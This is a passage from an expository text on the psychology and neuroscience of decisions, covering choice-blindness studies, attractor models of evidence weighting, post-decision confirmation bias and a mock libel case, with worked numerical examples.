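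In both experiments, people's pupils widened more after swaps than after real choices, whether or not they objected, and the amount of widening did not predict who would object. But sorting the trials left small groups. The first experiment had only 16 usable recordings, from 11 people, of swaps that participants had neither mentioned nor marked, and the widening on these was too slight to be certain. With faces, pupils widened even on such swaps. People may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten them, or pupils may be able to respond to a mismatch that the person is not aware of.

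The Lund researchers had used pupil dilation to argue the opposite. In the 2013 paper, Johansson and colleagues cited unpublished recordings in which pupils widened only when people detected the swap. According to Grassi and colleagues, Philip Pärnamets and others in the Lund group found widening on unreported swaps in a 2023 preprint, but attributed it to mental effort.

Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of covert detection conclusive. It is strong for colour photographs on a screen, but the card trick differs in several ways. Their participants had eight swaps instead of three, and objected more often as the swaps went on. On the first swap, where repetition mattered less, 10 of the 41 people objected, while 31 marked it afterwards. A computer fault is also easier to imagine than a card changing in someone's hand, so a person at the Lund table had more reason to doubt their own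 memory.

In three experiments reported in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) gave participants hints about how competent the experimenter was. Those who had reason to think him unreliable were more likely to report a mismatch. They may have noticed all along and felt freer to say so, but they may also have started checking more carefully or trusted their own memory over the experimenter's version of events.

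### Forgetting, changing one's mind or keeping quiet

Someone who calmly explains a swapped choice may have too weak a record of the original choice to compare with the card. They then believe they chose a face they had rejected, which philosophers call choice error. On the choice-change reading, the person prefers the face in their hand by the time they explain it, and is wrong only in thinking they preferred it all along. Or the person may have noticed the swap and decided not to mention it.

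Participants noticing the changed answers and staying silent wouldn't easily explain the political study's results on its own. They had a button for correcting answers and an experimenter who encouraged them to use it, and someone who was merely playing along had little reason to continue doing so on paper a week later. Arguing for a position can change people's minds even when they know it isn't their own. Strandberg and colleagues describe a 1954 experiment by the psychologists Janis and King, in which people who argued for a prediction as a role play were more likely to adopt it than a passive group. This effect could account for some of the shift among participants who had to explain their answers, but not for the shift among those who only read them aloud.

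The evidence from faces is harder to interpret. In the 2013 study, people who had detected a swap returned to their original choice 83% of the time, nearly twice as often as those who had not. If most of those who said nothing had also noticed, one might expect them to return to it as often. But people who hardly cared which face they chose would be less likely to complain and more likely to choose differently next time. The later choices also cannot distinguish choice error from choice change, since a person might first believe they had chosen a face and only later come to prefer it.

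The explanation may therefore differ between experiments. Covert detection accounts for most of the unreported swaps among the colour photographs, and probably for a fair share of those among faces on a screen. In the political study, at least some people seem to have believed the false answer or adopted it. One person might also notice that something is odd, doubt their memory and accept what the card shows, all within a few seconds.

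If the choice left no usable record, the explanation is sincere but false, and asking for more detail will only get more description of the wrong face. Checking the explanation would require another record, such as a video of the person pointing. If the person's preference changed, "I like her because of her dark hair" could be true even though "I chose her because of her dark hair" is false, so it matters whether the question is about the present or the past.

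If a person noticed the swap, they still remembered their choice, and their explanation was not a confabulation because they did not believe it. An experimenter could learn more by making it as easy to object as to play along. The explanation can still sound convincing. Of the ten people who never objected to a swapped photograph, eight said afterwards that they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen.

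## Decision circuits that give more weight to early or late evidence

Some of the people who explained a swapped photograph may no longer have had a usable memory of the face they had chosen. A person can also remember a choice but have no record of how the evidence led to it. Neuroscientists study how evidence leads to a choice by using decisions much simpler than judging faces. In a typical experiment, someone watches two flickering discs for a second or more and then says which was brighter overall. The experimenter controls the brightness at every moment and can later work out which moments influenced the choice. People often give more weight to the beginning or the end, although every moment should count equally.

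### Two groups of neurons that compete

A widely used model explains these choices with two groups of neurons, one for each disc. The neurons in each group excite one another, so an active group tends to stay active. Both groups also excite a shared set of inhibitory neurons, which dampen both groups. If the left disc flickers brightly, the left group gains a small lead and strengthens it by exciting itself. It also suppresses the right group through the inhibitory neurons, and the right group then does less to suppress the left. The lead grows until the left group fires fast and the right group slowly, and the network stays in that state.

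Prat-Ortega, Wimmer and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible categorization in perceptual decision making*, simulated a network of this kind with 1,000 neurons in each competing group and 500 inhibitory neurons. They did most of their analysis on a much simpler model, in which a single number, x, stands for the state of the whole network. It is positive when the left group leads and negative when the right group leads. In convenient units, x changes according to

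τ dx/dt = x − x³ + S(t),

where S(t) is the net evidence at time t, positive when it favours the left disc, and τ sets how quickly x responds. Without any evidence, an x between 0 and 1 rises towards 1, because x is then larger than x³, and an x above 1 falls back. The same happens around −1 on the negative side. Like the marble on the tray with two hollows, x rolls into one of two valleys, at +1 and −1, with a ridge between them at 0. Physicists call this landscape a double-well potential, and the two valley floors are the circuit's attractors. The full model also has an adjustable ridge height and random noise inside the circuit.

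A perfect integrator has no x − x³ term. It adds up the evidence and chooses left if the total is positive, so the order of the evidence doesn't affect the choice.

### The same evidence in a different order

To see the effect of the extra term, we can move x in steps, starting at x = 0 and adding 0.5(x − x³) plus the input at each step.

| Inputs, in order | x after each input | Where x settles | Sum of inputs |
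|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4, 0, 0, −0.4 | 0.40, 0.57, 0.76, 0.52 | +1 | 0 |
| −0.4, 0, 0, +0.4 | −0.40, −0.57, −0.76, −0.52 | −1 | 0 |
| +0.4, 0, 0, −0.8 | 0.40, 0.57, 0.76, 0.12 | +1 | −0.4 |
| +0.4, 0, 0, −1.2 | 0.40, 0.57, 0.76, −0.28 | −1 | −0.8 |
| +1.2, 0, 0, −1.2 | 1.20, 0.94, 0.99, −0.20 | −1 | 0 |

In the first row, the evidence is evenly balanced, but the circuit chooses left. During the two steps without input, x climbs from 0.40 to 0.76, and the opposing input then arrives too late to cancel the lead. Reversing the order of the inputs, as in the second row, reverses the choice. In the third row, the circuit still chooses left even though the evidence favours the right by two to one, because it gives more weight to early evidence (primacy). By the fourth step, it takes an opposing input of more than 0.92 to undo an early input of 0.4.

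An input of −1.2 is strong enough to push x over the ridge, so the late evidence determines the choice. A perfect integrator would also choose right in the fourth row, since the inputs sum to −0.8. The last row is a clearer case of recency, because the inputs cancel out and the circuit's choice still follows the later one. The strong early input carries x past +1, but x slides back to the valley floor, so the extra strength of that input is lost before the opposing input arrives.

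Once x has settled, it doesn't show which sequence led to it. The first and third rows both end at +1, as does a sequence of unanimous evidence such as +0.4, 0, 0, +0.4. Right after the last input, x is 0.52 for the balanced sequence and 1.32 for the unanimous one, so the circuit still holds some information about which it received. Four steps later the two values are less than 0.001 apart, and a little noise would hide that difference.

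### Stronger fluctuations and longer viewing

The evidence in these experiments has a steady part, which makes one answer correct, and fluctuations around it. Prat-Ortega and colleagues varied the size of the fluctuations in the model. When the fluctuations are weak, x falls into one valley and stays there, so only the evidence that arrives before it settles can affect the choice. When they are strong, they carry x back and forth over the ridge, and the choice depends on which valley x occupies at the end. The model therefore moves from primacy to recency as the fluctuations grow.

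The change can be abrupt because the crossing rate is roughly proportional to exp(−2h/σ²), where h is the height of the ridge above the valley floor and σ is the size of the fluctuations, including the circuit's own noise. If 2h/σ² is 8, doubling σ reduces it to 2 and makes crossings about 400 times as frequent.

Longer viewing has a similar effect even if the fluctuations stay the same size, because x has more time to cross. If x crosses once every five seconds on average, it has an 18% chance of crossing at least once in the first second and a 63% chance in five seconds.

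In a range between the two extremes, early and late evidence have similar influence. Prat-Ortega and colleagues call this flexible categorization. In this range, the circuit reaches 82% of what a noiseless perfect integrator would achieve, by their measure of how much the fluctuations affect the choice. It does well because its reversals tend to be corrections. If left is the correct answer, the steady evidence tilts the landscape to the left, so x escapes more easily from the wrong valley than from the correct one.

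Suppose, with invented numbers, that x first falls into the correct valley in 70% of trials. If it later escapes from the wrong valley 40% of the time and from the correct valley 5% of the time, the final choice is right in 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 78.5% of trials. In 12% of all trials, x first falls into the wrong valley and then moves to the correct one, where it settles into the same state as if it had been there from the start.

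Noise inside the circuit can also decide the outcome. The researchers ran the model many times on one stimulus whose evidence added up to exactly zero and measured how often two runs gave the same choice. The runs agreed 97.8% of the time with small fluctuations and 100% with large ones, but only 51.7% of the time, close to chance, with intermediate ones. In the intermediate case, x crossed the ridge only if the stimulus and the internal noise happened to push it in the same direction, so an explanation that mentioned only the stimulus would leave out the noise that helped settle the choice.

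### The flickering discs

The main human evidence comes from *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism* (Bronfman, Brezis and Usher, 2016). In the first experiment, 13 people watched two discs for one, two or three seconds while the brightness of each changed every tenth of a second, then chose the one that was brighter overall. On most trials, the researchers strengthened or weakened the evidence during one fifth of the display and adjusted the rest to keep the total the same. If a change in the first fifth affected accuracy more than an equal change in the second fifth, people were giving the first fifth more weight.

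In the one-second and two-second displays, the first fifth carried more weight than the second fifth. In the three-second displays, the first and last fifths both carried more weight than the second fifth, and 20 other people showed the same pattern in two further experiments. Another eight people watched five-second displays and gave most weight to the end.

People did use the later evidence, since their accuracy rose from 73% at one second to 80% at three. But uneven weighting seems to have reduced accuracy. Among the 33 people who saw three-second displays, those who weighted the evidence more unevenly tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.5 between unevenness and accuracy.

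Bronfman and colleagues explained the shift with a circuit that changes during the trial. At first the competing groups inhibit each other strongly, which protects an early lead. The inhibition then weakens and the groups lose earlier evidence faster, so later evidence gains influence. Prat-Ortega and colleagues showed that the circuit doesn't have to change. They gave a double-well model the same brightness sequences that the 21 people in the first and last experiments had seen. With one fixed set of parameters, the model moved from primacy to recency as the displays got longer, much as the people had.

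This explanation is simpler, but the data do not establish that it is correct. Prat-Ortega and colleagues chose the settings to reproduce the shift, whereas Bronfman and colleagues fitted their more complicated model only to the three-second trials, and it then correctly predicted the pattern at the other lengths. The five-second data also came from different people, so nobody in these experiments showed the whole range from primacy to recency.

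The prediction about the size of the fluctuations has weaker support. The double-well model can become more accurate as fluctuations grow from small to moderate, because corrections become common in that range. In a preliminary analysis of a separate experiment, Prat-Ortega and colleagues found this rise in only a fraction of participants. For most, accuracy stayed level and then fell. The model also did not fully capture how participants' weighting of the evidence changed with fluctuation size.

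### Counting an expectation as evidence

Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2021), in *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference*, attribute primacy to how the brain's perceptual and decision areas exchange information. When someone judges whether most of a series of blurred images tilt left or right, and the first few seem to tilt left, it is reasonable to expect the next to tilt left too. That expectation helps the visual system interpret a blurry image. But if the decision area treats this interpretation as entirely new evidence, it counts its own expectation twice, which gives the early images extra weight.

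An ideal observer would subtract exactly what the expectation contributed. The researchers propose that the brain can only approximate this calculation and subtracts too little. In one of their simulations, the visual area represents its interpretation of each image with five random samples at a time. The bias shrinks as the number of samples increases.

A short formula shows the effect. Let belief be measured on the log-odds scale, where zero means that both answers are equally likely and independent pieces of evidence add up. After each image,

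new belief = (1 − λ) × old belief + evidence from the image.

An ideal observer has λ = 0. A negative λ makes the existing belief grow, as if the observer counted part of it again, and a positive λ makes it fade. If three images carry evidence of +1, 0 and −1, the ideal observer ends with a belief of 0. With λ = −0.3 the belief goes from 1 to 1.3 to 0.69, which favours the first image, and with λ = +0.3 it goes from 1 to 0.7 to −0.51, which favours the last.

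On this account, the bias should depend on why the task is difficult. The images may be hard to see, which the researchers call low sensory information, or they may be clear but only weakly indicate the right answer for the whole series, which the researchers call low category information. They tested 12 people, including some of the authors, in both conditions. In each trial, participants saw ten images for 83 milliseconds each.

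In the first condition the images were very noisy, but each had a 90% chance of tilting in the direction of the correct answer. In the second the images were clear, but the analysis used trials in which they split six to four or five to five between left and right. Someone who believes the answer is "left" has good reason to expect the next image to tilt left in the first condition, but much less in the second. Lange and colleagues therefore expected primacy to weaken or turn into recency when the images were clear.

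The researchers estimated the weight of each image from how well its tilt predicted a person's choices across many trials. Over the ten images, the weights mostly stayed level or fell when the images were noisy, and mostly stayed level or rose when they were clear. The difference between conditions was in the predicted direction for all 12 people and statistically significant for nine of them. The researchers had matched the conditions for difficulty, so the shift doesn't simply reflect one task being harder.

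A shift within the same person is good evidence that primacy isn't a fixed trait. It may also explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Studies that used faint motion in a cloud of dots, where the motion at each moment is hard to see but highly informative about the answer, tended to find primacy. Studies in which people counted clear clicks in each ear found that they gave early and late clicks equal weight.

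The researchers call this mechanism a perceptual confirmation bias. It operates while evidence is still arriving, whereas much research on confirmation bias concerns evidence that arrives after an explicit choice.

### Did people simply stop paying attention?

An older explanation of primacy is bounded integration. A person adds up the evidence evenly until the total reaches a limit, then decides and ignores the rest. On any one trial she weighs each image either fully or not at all, but she reaches the limit at different times on different trials, so the average weight falls gradually from the first image to the last. She could truthfully say that she weighed everything equally until she had decided.

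Lange and colleagues fitted a model that allowed both a limit and a positive or negative λ. With noisy images λ was negative for every observer, and with clear images it was positive. Setting λ to zero eliminated about 99% of the primacy with noisy images, while removing only the limit eliminated about 18%. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because a growing belief also reaches a limit sooner.

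This is strong evidence against bounded integration as the main cause in this experiment. It is weaker evidence for double counting in particular, because a negative λ describes any process in which an early lead grows, including competition between two groups of neurons.

Lange and colleagues argue that competition inside a decision area can't explain their results, because models of such competition usually receive the evidence in log odds, and the log odds per image were about the same in both conditions. This objection depends on the input being log odds. If the decision circuit received the strength of each image's tilt instead, the clear images would produce much larger fluctuations, and the double-well model would also seem to predict a shift towards recency.

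A third explanation is sensory adaptation. Neurons in sensory areas often respond less as a stimulus continues, which would weaken late evidence before it reached the decision circuit. Adaptation could contribute to primacy, but it can't easily explain why people gave extra weight to the last fifth of a three-second display. Sensory changes could explain the results of Lange and colleagues only if sensory neurons became less responsive during the noisy series and more responsive during the clear one.

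Chattoraj, Wen and Haefner (2024) later tested these accounts in *Comparing primacy effects across different temporal scales* by changing how long each image lasted, in two experiments with ten people each. If adaptation causes primacy, the weights should fall with the time since the series began, but if double counting causes it, they should fall with the number of images shown. In the first experiment, which kept the number of images the same, the weights for different image durations matched much better when compared by image number than by elapsed time. That counts against adaptation and against a double-well circuit whose speed never changes.

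The second experiment gave the same result for images lasting 42 and 83 milliseconds. When images lasted only 17 milliseconds, the weights matched better by elapsed time, perhaps because neurons in the visual system blend images that arrive so quickly.

In *Strategic and Dynamic Temporal Weighting for Perceptual Decisions in Humans and Macaques*, observers judged the direction of moving patterns and learned to give more weight to whichever part of the display had the strongest motion. According to the paper, the extra weight on early evidence probably came from changes in both sensory processing and decision mechanisms. A person's weighting can therefore depend on both recent trials and the circuit that makes the choice.

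### Telling people to weigh everything equally

The bias can persist even when people are told, in effect, to weigh all the evidence equally. Yoo, Bahg and colleagues (2025), in *People display consistent recency and primacy effects in behavior and neural activity*, asked participants for an average and paid them according to how close they came to it. Participants watched 30 pairs of pictures in a row, each for about 1.4 seconds. Some trials showed grids of black and white squares, and others showed snack foods that the participants had rated earlier. Throughout the series, they moved a slider with a joystick to show which side had been better on average so far, and by how much.

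The researchers analysed data from 38 people, who gave considerable extra weight to recent pairs and some to early ones. People with a strong bias in one task tended to have a similar bias in the other. The average bonus was $2.63 out of a possible $10. Some of the error could come from steering the joystick or misjudging the pictures, though neither would obviously favour recent pairs in both tasks.

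The slider shows a person's current estimate of the average, but not her account of how she reached it. The study includes one such account, from a questionnaire given afterwards. One participant said they had tracked the difference within each pair instead of the average, and Yoo and colleagues excluded that person for misunderstanding the task.

### What a person could say about such a decision

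Apart from that questionnaire, these experiments measured only choices and estimates, so what they imply about explanations is an inference. Suppose someone watches the flickering discs for one second, chooses left and says she gave every part of the display equal weight. If she weighed the evidence as most of Bronfman's participants did, she would be wrong. After five seconds, the same statement would be wrong in the opposite direction. It would be roughly true if her circuit were in the range where early and late evidence have similar influence.

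If only a settled state at +1 remained from the decision, she couldn't use it to correct her explanation, because the state would be the same if she had weighed everything equally and reached the same answer. She might still give the right explanation by guessing that first impressions usually matter most, but that guess would come from a general theory about people.

A person who counts her own expectation as evidence should end up surer than the evidence warrants, and the noisy images that produce the most primacy should also produce the most excess confidence. Lange and colleagues report that follow-up work confirmed higher confidence with the noisy images. If she used her feeling of certainty to judge how well the evidence had supported her choice, she would be relying on a feeling that the bias had inflated.

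It is uncertain whether the brain also keeps the exact strength of early evidence. Prat-Ortega and colleagues reanalysed two studies in which people saw two short bursts of moving dots, up to about a second apart, and judged the direction of both together. The length of the gap did not affect accuracy. A double-well circuit would behave this way because x stays in its valley during the gap, whereas noise would gradually blur a perfect integrator's running total. People may therefore have remembered a category such as "leftward" but not the exact strength of the first burst. However, the researchers point out that a memory of the exact strength would fit the results equally well if it had very little noise.

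They also note that different brain areas can hold the same evidence at the same time, some in more categorical form than others. A person might therefore have a fuller record elsewhere in the brain, such as a visual memory of the left disc flaring at the start. To simplify their model, Lange and colleagues assume that the brain can't go back to earlier images while it is deciding, but they did not test this.

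Someone who remembers one display well might still not detect the bias. Lange and colleagues needed at least 1,500 trials per condition, and a measurement of the tilt in every image, to estimate a single observer's weights. An observer who remembered that the left disc had flared early would still have to know whether the same flare at the end would have changed her answer. She could judge this from a theory about herself or from some trace of how the decision developed. An experimenter could look for such a trace by asking people how much each part of a display influenced them and comparing their answers with the measured weights, as Morris and colleagues did with the features of homes.

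## How a judgement changes the weight given to evidence

In most of the experiments with flickering discs and blurred images, people gave a single answer after seeing all the evidence, but outside the laboratory people often settle on an answer and then learn more. Suppose the tenant has chosen a heating engineer and finds a bad review of the firm before she rings. She may take it less seriously than she would have before deciding. She may also start to think more highly of the good reviews she had already read. Psychologists have found both effects, the first mainly in judgements about dots, discs and numbers, and the second in a mock legal case. Either could leave her with reasons that look stronger than the ones that led to her choice.

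### Evidence that arrives after a choice

Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*, showed ten people two clouds of moving dots, one after the other, and asked for the average direction of both. After the first cloud, people also had to say whether it had moved clockwise or counter-clockwise of a reference line. The second cloud could agree or conflict with that answer.

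A final estimate that leans towards the earlier choice doesn't by itself show a bias. Someone who happens to see the first cloud as more clockwise than it was will probably answer "clockwise", and her final estimate will also be too far clockwise, even if the choice had no effect on it. The researchers therefore measured how strongly the second cloud affected the estimate. In their model,

estimate = w₁ × first direction + w₂ × second direction + noise,

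where the directions are the ones the person perceives, errors included. They fitted one pair of weights to the trials in which the second cloud agreed with the choice and another pair to the trials in which it conflicted. An unbiased person would have the same w₂ in both. In fact w₂ was larger when the second cloud agreed. Compared with the first cloud, people gave agreeing evidence more weight and conflicting evidence less.

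People's estimates separated neighbouring directions of the second cloud better when that cloud agreed with their choice. A change in the weight given to the cloud can produce this difference, but a fixed push of every later estimate towards the chosen side can't. Suppose the second cloud normally has a weight of 0.5, so that second clouds at 10° and 20° lead to estimates 5° apart. A fixed push of a few degrees moves both estimates equally and leaves them 5° apart. If agreement raises the weight to 0.6, they end up 6° apart, and if conflict lowers it to 0.4, they end up 4° apart. Some participants seem to have had a fixed push as well as a change in weight.

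Talluri and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with numbers. In that task, 21 people saw eight numbers, said whether the average was above or below 50, saw eight more and then estimated the average of all sixteen. Both experiments had few participants, but seeing the pattern in such different tasks supports the finding, since a number on a screen is much harder to misperceive than a faint drift of dots.

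### Choosing turns recency into primacy

Both experiments also included trials in which people pressed a button halfway through without judging anything. *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2021) compared these with the trials that required a choice. People gave more weight to the second half of the evidence after a button press, but more weight to the first half after a choice.

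In the flickering-disc experiments, the length of the display shifted people between primacy and recency. Here, the same people saw the same kind of evidence for the same time, and the difference came from having to choose. They learned whether they had to choose only after the first half, so they can't have watched that half more carefully on trials with a choice. The choice seems to have changed the influence of evidence they had already seen.

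The two weights added up to almost the same total with and without a choice, and people's estimates followed the true average about equally well, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the change in weights. People who lost more sensitivity to the second half also tended to show stronger confirmation bias, which suggests that the two effects have a common cause.

### Evidence that the brain registered but used less

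Conflicting evidence could lose influence at either of two stages. The brain might register it less precisely, a fault in encoding, or register it well but use it less in producing the answer, a fault in readout. Later processing can't restore information lost in encoding, but if the fault is in readout, the brain held the information at least briefly.

Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025) set out to distinguish these possibilities in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the weak magnetic fields that active neurons produce, to record the brain activity of 30 people. On each trial, twelve small chequered discs appeared one at a time at different angles around the centre of a screen, each for a tenth of a second. The angles were scattered around a hidden average, which participants estimated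 with a joystick at the end of the trial.

After the sixth disc, participants in some trials chose whether the hidden average lay to the left or right of a reference line. In other trials, they saw a cue, which they knew to be correct 75% of the time, and pressed a button unrelated to the cue. The researchers could then compare the effect of a person's own judgement with that of outside information.

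The main analysis used only trials in which the hidden average was within 4° of the line, and measured each disc's influence as the mutual information between its position and the final estimate. The seventh and eighth discs had more influence if they fell on the side the person had just chosen. A cue had a similar but weaker effect, even though cues were right more often than people's own choices on these difficult trials (67% against 59%). The bias clearly affected only those two discs out of the six that followed.

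To find the stage at which conflicting discs lost influence, Park and colleagues calculated how much information the activity in each brain area carried about a disc's position, which measures encoding, and about the estimate the person was going to give. They measured readout with a third quantity, intersection information, which counts only the information about the disc that also appears in the estimate. They needed this third quantity because an area can contain information about a disc that never affects the answer, and its activity can predict the answer for reasons unrelated to the disc, such as a habit of pushing the joystick to the left.

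Activity in visual areas of the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the head, carried about as much information about conflicting discs as about agreeing ones. But intersection information was higher for the agreeing discs. People with a larger difference in intersection information tended to show a larger bias in their estimates, whereas differences in encoding did not predict the bias.

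The researchers suggest that the readout no longer matches the pattern of activity that represents a conflicting disc. In a simple example with two groups of neurons, only the first group responds to a disc's position. If the readout gives the first group a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, the disc has its full effect. If the weights change to 0.5 and 0.87, which turns the readout by 60 degrees, the disc has half that effect, even though the first group represents it exactly as before.

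The evidence that readout differed is stronger than the evidence that encoding stayed the same. After a cue, the data favoured equal encoding by nearly 5 to 1. After a choice, they favoured it by less than 3 to 1, although the small difference that appeared was in favour of the conflicting discs, which makes a loss of encoding less likely. Magnetoencephalography also blends the signals of many neurons, and the researchers averaged over separate components of the activity, so they could have missed a difference in how the components combine. They write that their findings "refute" the encoding account, which seems slightly too strong for the trials with a choice.

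If Park's group is right, some earlier models put the bias in the wrong place. *Neural network mechanisms underlying post-decision biases* (Wimmer, 2022), a conference presentation, describes a network model in which the decision circuit sends two kinds of feedback. One makes the circuit that adds up the evidence less sensitive to everything that follows. The other goes to the sensory circuit and favours evidence that agrees with the choice. This would account for both effects that Talluri and colleagues found to be linked, but the second kind of feedback changes encoding, and Park's group found no sign of such a change.

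A person may be unable to mention a conflicting disc later even if her brain encoded it well. The information about each disc peaked about 150 milliseconds after the disc appeared, and participants reported only a side and an average, so the experiment can't show whether they remembered individual discs. Someone who said "most of the later discs were on the left as well" might be leaving out discs that her brain had registered accurately a second earlier.

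### Confidence and conflicting evidence

*Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues, 2020) examines how the bias depends on how sure people are. Participants judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, rated their confidence, then saw a second cloud and decided again. The second cloud always moved in the same direction as the first, so anyone who had made a mistake could correct it.

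In the first study, the researchers altered the dots in a way that made the 28 participants slightly more confident on average but no more accurate. People whose confidence rose more tended to become less likely to change their minds, with a correlation of −0.69.

In the third study, with 25 people, the researchers trained a program to tell from brain activity whether someone was heading for "left" or "right", and followed this brain signal while the second cloud was on the screen. After a confident choice, the signal moved readily towards the correct answer if the new evidence confirmed the choice, but hardly moved if the evidence conflicted with it.

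This signal reflects the developing decision rather than how well the brain represents the dots, so the result is consistent with a fault in either readout or encoding. The design also has a weakness, because conflicting evidence appeared only after mistakes and people may have been less attentive on those trials. But inattention would not easily explain why the effect was stronger after confident choices.

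A bias in the first decision could in this way make the next one worse. In Lange and colleagues' account, people gain extra confidence by counting their own expectation as evidence. That confidence would make them less responsive to evidence that contradicts them. They may also come across less contradictory evidence. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* reports that people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already think.

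### A choice can move the memory behind it

A choice can affect people's memory of what they saw before choosing, as well as their response to something new. Gu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Attractor dynamics of working memory explain a concurrent evolution*, briefly showed people a striped pattern and had them reproduce its tilt from memory 16.5 seconds later. Either 4.5 or 10.5 seconds after the pattern disappeared, people judged whether the tilt they remembered was clockwise or counter-clockwise of a pair of dots. Their final estimates leaned towards the side they had chosen, even though they saw no further evidence about the pattern.

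Part of this would happen even if the choice had no effect, because a random error in memory influences both the choice and the estimate. But if choosing pushes the memory towards the chosen side, the estimates should be most spread out when the dots are nearly in line with the pattern, because people then choose different sides on different trials. The researchers found this extra spread.

The memories also moved towards diagonal tilts during the wait, which suggests that working memory has attractors of its own, meaning values that memories drift towards. A model with this drift fitted people's answers better than one in which memories only become noisier. The researchers then trained artificial neural networks on the same task. In these networks, one population of units stored the tilt, two others competed to determine the choice, and feedback from the competing populations shifted the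 memory.

In this experiment, the decision changed participants' memory of the pattern. If a participant explained her choice by saying that the pattern had been clearly clockwise, she would be relying on a memory that the choice itself may have altered.

### When relying on an earlier choice helps

A person with a poor memory can benefit from trusting a choice she made while the evidence was fresh. Suppose a quantity is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and she notes at once whether it is positive or negative. Later she remembers the exact value with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. Her best estimate from this memory alone has a root-mean-square error of 0.71. If she remembered only the sign, her best estimate would be 0.80 with that sign, and its error would be 0.60, so the sign is a better guide than the remembered value. If the memory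 error had a standard deviation of only 0.5, the remembered value would be the better guide, with an error of 0.45.

In *Recurrent neural networks with imperfect memory show confirmation bias*, Maechler, Soni and Stocker (2026) trained artificial networks to choose a side and then estimate the average of a sequence of samples. They added noise to every unit at every step to make memory unreliable. Training rewarded only accurate estimates and did not penalise a network for contradicting its choice. Networks with access to their earlier choice still learned to rely on it. Their estimates became biased, but their errors were smaller than those of networks without that access.

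This is a conference abstract, and it doesn't give the size of the advantage. The argument also justifies only part of what people do. People who have forgotten the early evidence have a reason to rely on their choice instead, but they shouldn't discount a clear new observation just because it contradicts that choice. They would need a reason to think the new source is less reliable.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether people can avoid the bias. Park and colleagues suggest that incentives and training might reduce it, since the brain has encoded the neglected evidence. Maechler and colleagues report that in their experiments, estimates remained biased even when participants received detailed feedback and were paid for accuracy. The two groups share an author, Alan Stocker, and used similar tasks, so the second finding counts against Park and colleagues' suggestion, at least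 for quick judgements of this kind.

### A libel case

Legal arguments are closer to what people usually mean by reasons. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked students to act as judges in an invented lawsuit. An investor, Jack Smith, had posted a negative message about a software company called Quest on an Internet bulletin board. Quest's share price then collapsed, and the company went bankrupt and sued him for libel.

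The two sides disagreed on six points. They disputed whether the message was well founded, whether the message or bad management had ruined the company, whether Smith had acted out of spite, and whether he had broken a company rule about giving notice. They also disputed whether the law should regulate speech on the Internet, and whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which can be sued for libel, or a telephone system, which can't.

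Before the students knew anything about the case, they rated similar claims, presented as separate questions about various companies and policies, on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. The researchers converted the ratings so that positive scores favoured Quest and negative scores favoured Smith, and averaged them over the points of dispute. The second experiment was smaller, with a week between the sessions and five points of dispute instead of six.

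| Experiment and verdict | Before reading the case | After the verdict | Earlier ratings as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, for Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 | not asked |
| First, for Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 | not asked |
| Second, for Quest | −0.34 | 0.94 | −0.36 |
| Second, for Smith | −0.30 | −1.03 | −1.32 |

In the first experiment, the difference between the two groups grew from about 0.6 points to 3. The 48 students in the main analysis split almost evenly, 26 for Quest and 22 for Smith, so the case was not clear-cut. Yet three-quarters of them rated their confidence in their verdict at one of the top two levels on a five-point scale.

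The shifts formed a pattern that Holyoak and Simon call coherence. Before the case, a student's opinion on one point barely predicted her opinion on the others. Only two of the 21 correlations among the six points and the eventual verdict were reliably positive then, compared with 20 afterwards. At first, the students found it mildly persuasive to compare the Internet to a newspaper and also to a telephone, whichever side they later took. By the end, those who liked the newspaper comparison tended to reject the telephone one, and vice versa.

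### Verdict and arguments that support each other

Holyoak and Simon explain this with a constraint-satisfaction network. Each unit stands for an argument or a verdict, and its activity shows how far the person accepts it. Units excite one another if they fit together and inhibit one another if they conflict. The links work in both directions, so a verdict also supports the arguments for it. The network updates all the units repeatedly until they stop changing.

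A much smaller network shows how this works. Suppose three arguments have scores of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 when someone considers them separately, where a positive score favours Quest. In each round, the verdict is the average of the three scores, and each argument's new score is its original score plus 0.8 times the verdict.

| Round | First argument | Second argument | Third argument | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
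| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 | −0.12 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Settled | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The first argument doubles in strength. The third changes from a point against Quest to a point in its favour, though the person has learned nothing new about it.

In this version, someone who knew how strongly the verdict fed back could still recover the original scores by subtracting 0.4 from each final score. With stronger feedback, they couldn't. If the verdict has a weight of 1.2 and no score can exceed 1, all three arguments finish at 1, and so would three arguments that started at 0.2, 0.2 and −0.1. The network then settles into the same state from different starting points, as the double-well circuit does.

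The researchers' own simulation used separate units for the two sides of each dispute, and rival verdicts strongly inhibited each other. Its imaginary judge began with weak opinions that did not consistently favour either side, though the dislike of regulating the Internet was slightly stronger than the rest. After reading the case, the judge decided firmly for Smith, accepted every argument on his side and rejected every argument for Quest. The simulation updated its units partly at random, so other runs of the same network could end with the opposite verdict and opinions.

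The real students resembled this judge in one respect. In the first experiment, the only early question that predicted the verdict was whether the law should regulate communication on the Internet. Answers to it averaged 1.96 among students who later decided for Quest and −1.09 among those who decided for Smith.

A simulation can show that a network of this kind can produce the pattern, but not that people's brains contain such a network. The researchers chose the network's links themselves and did not try to match the size of the students' shifts.

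### Did the reasons move before the verdict?

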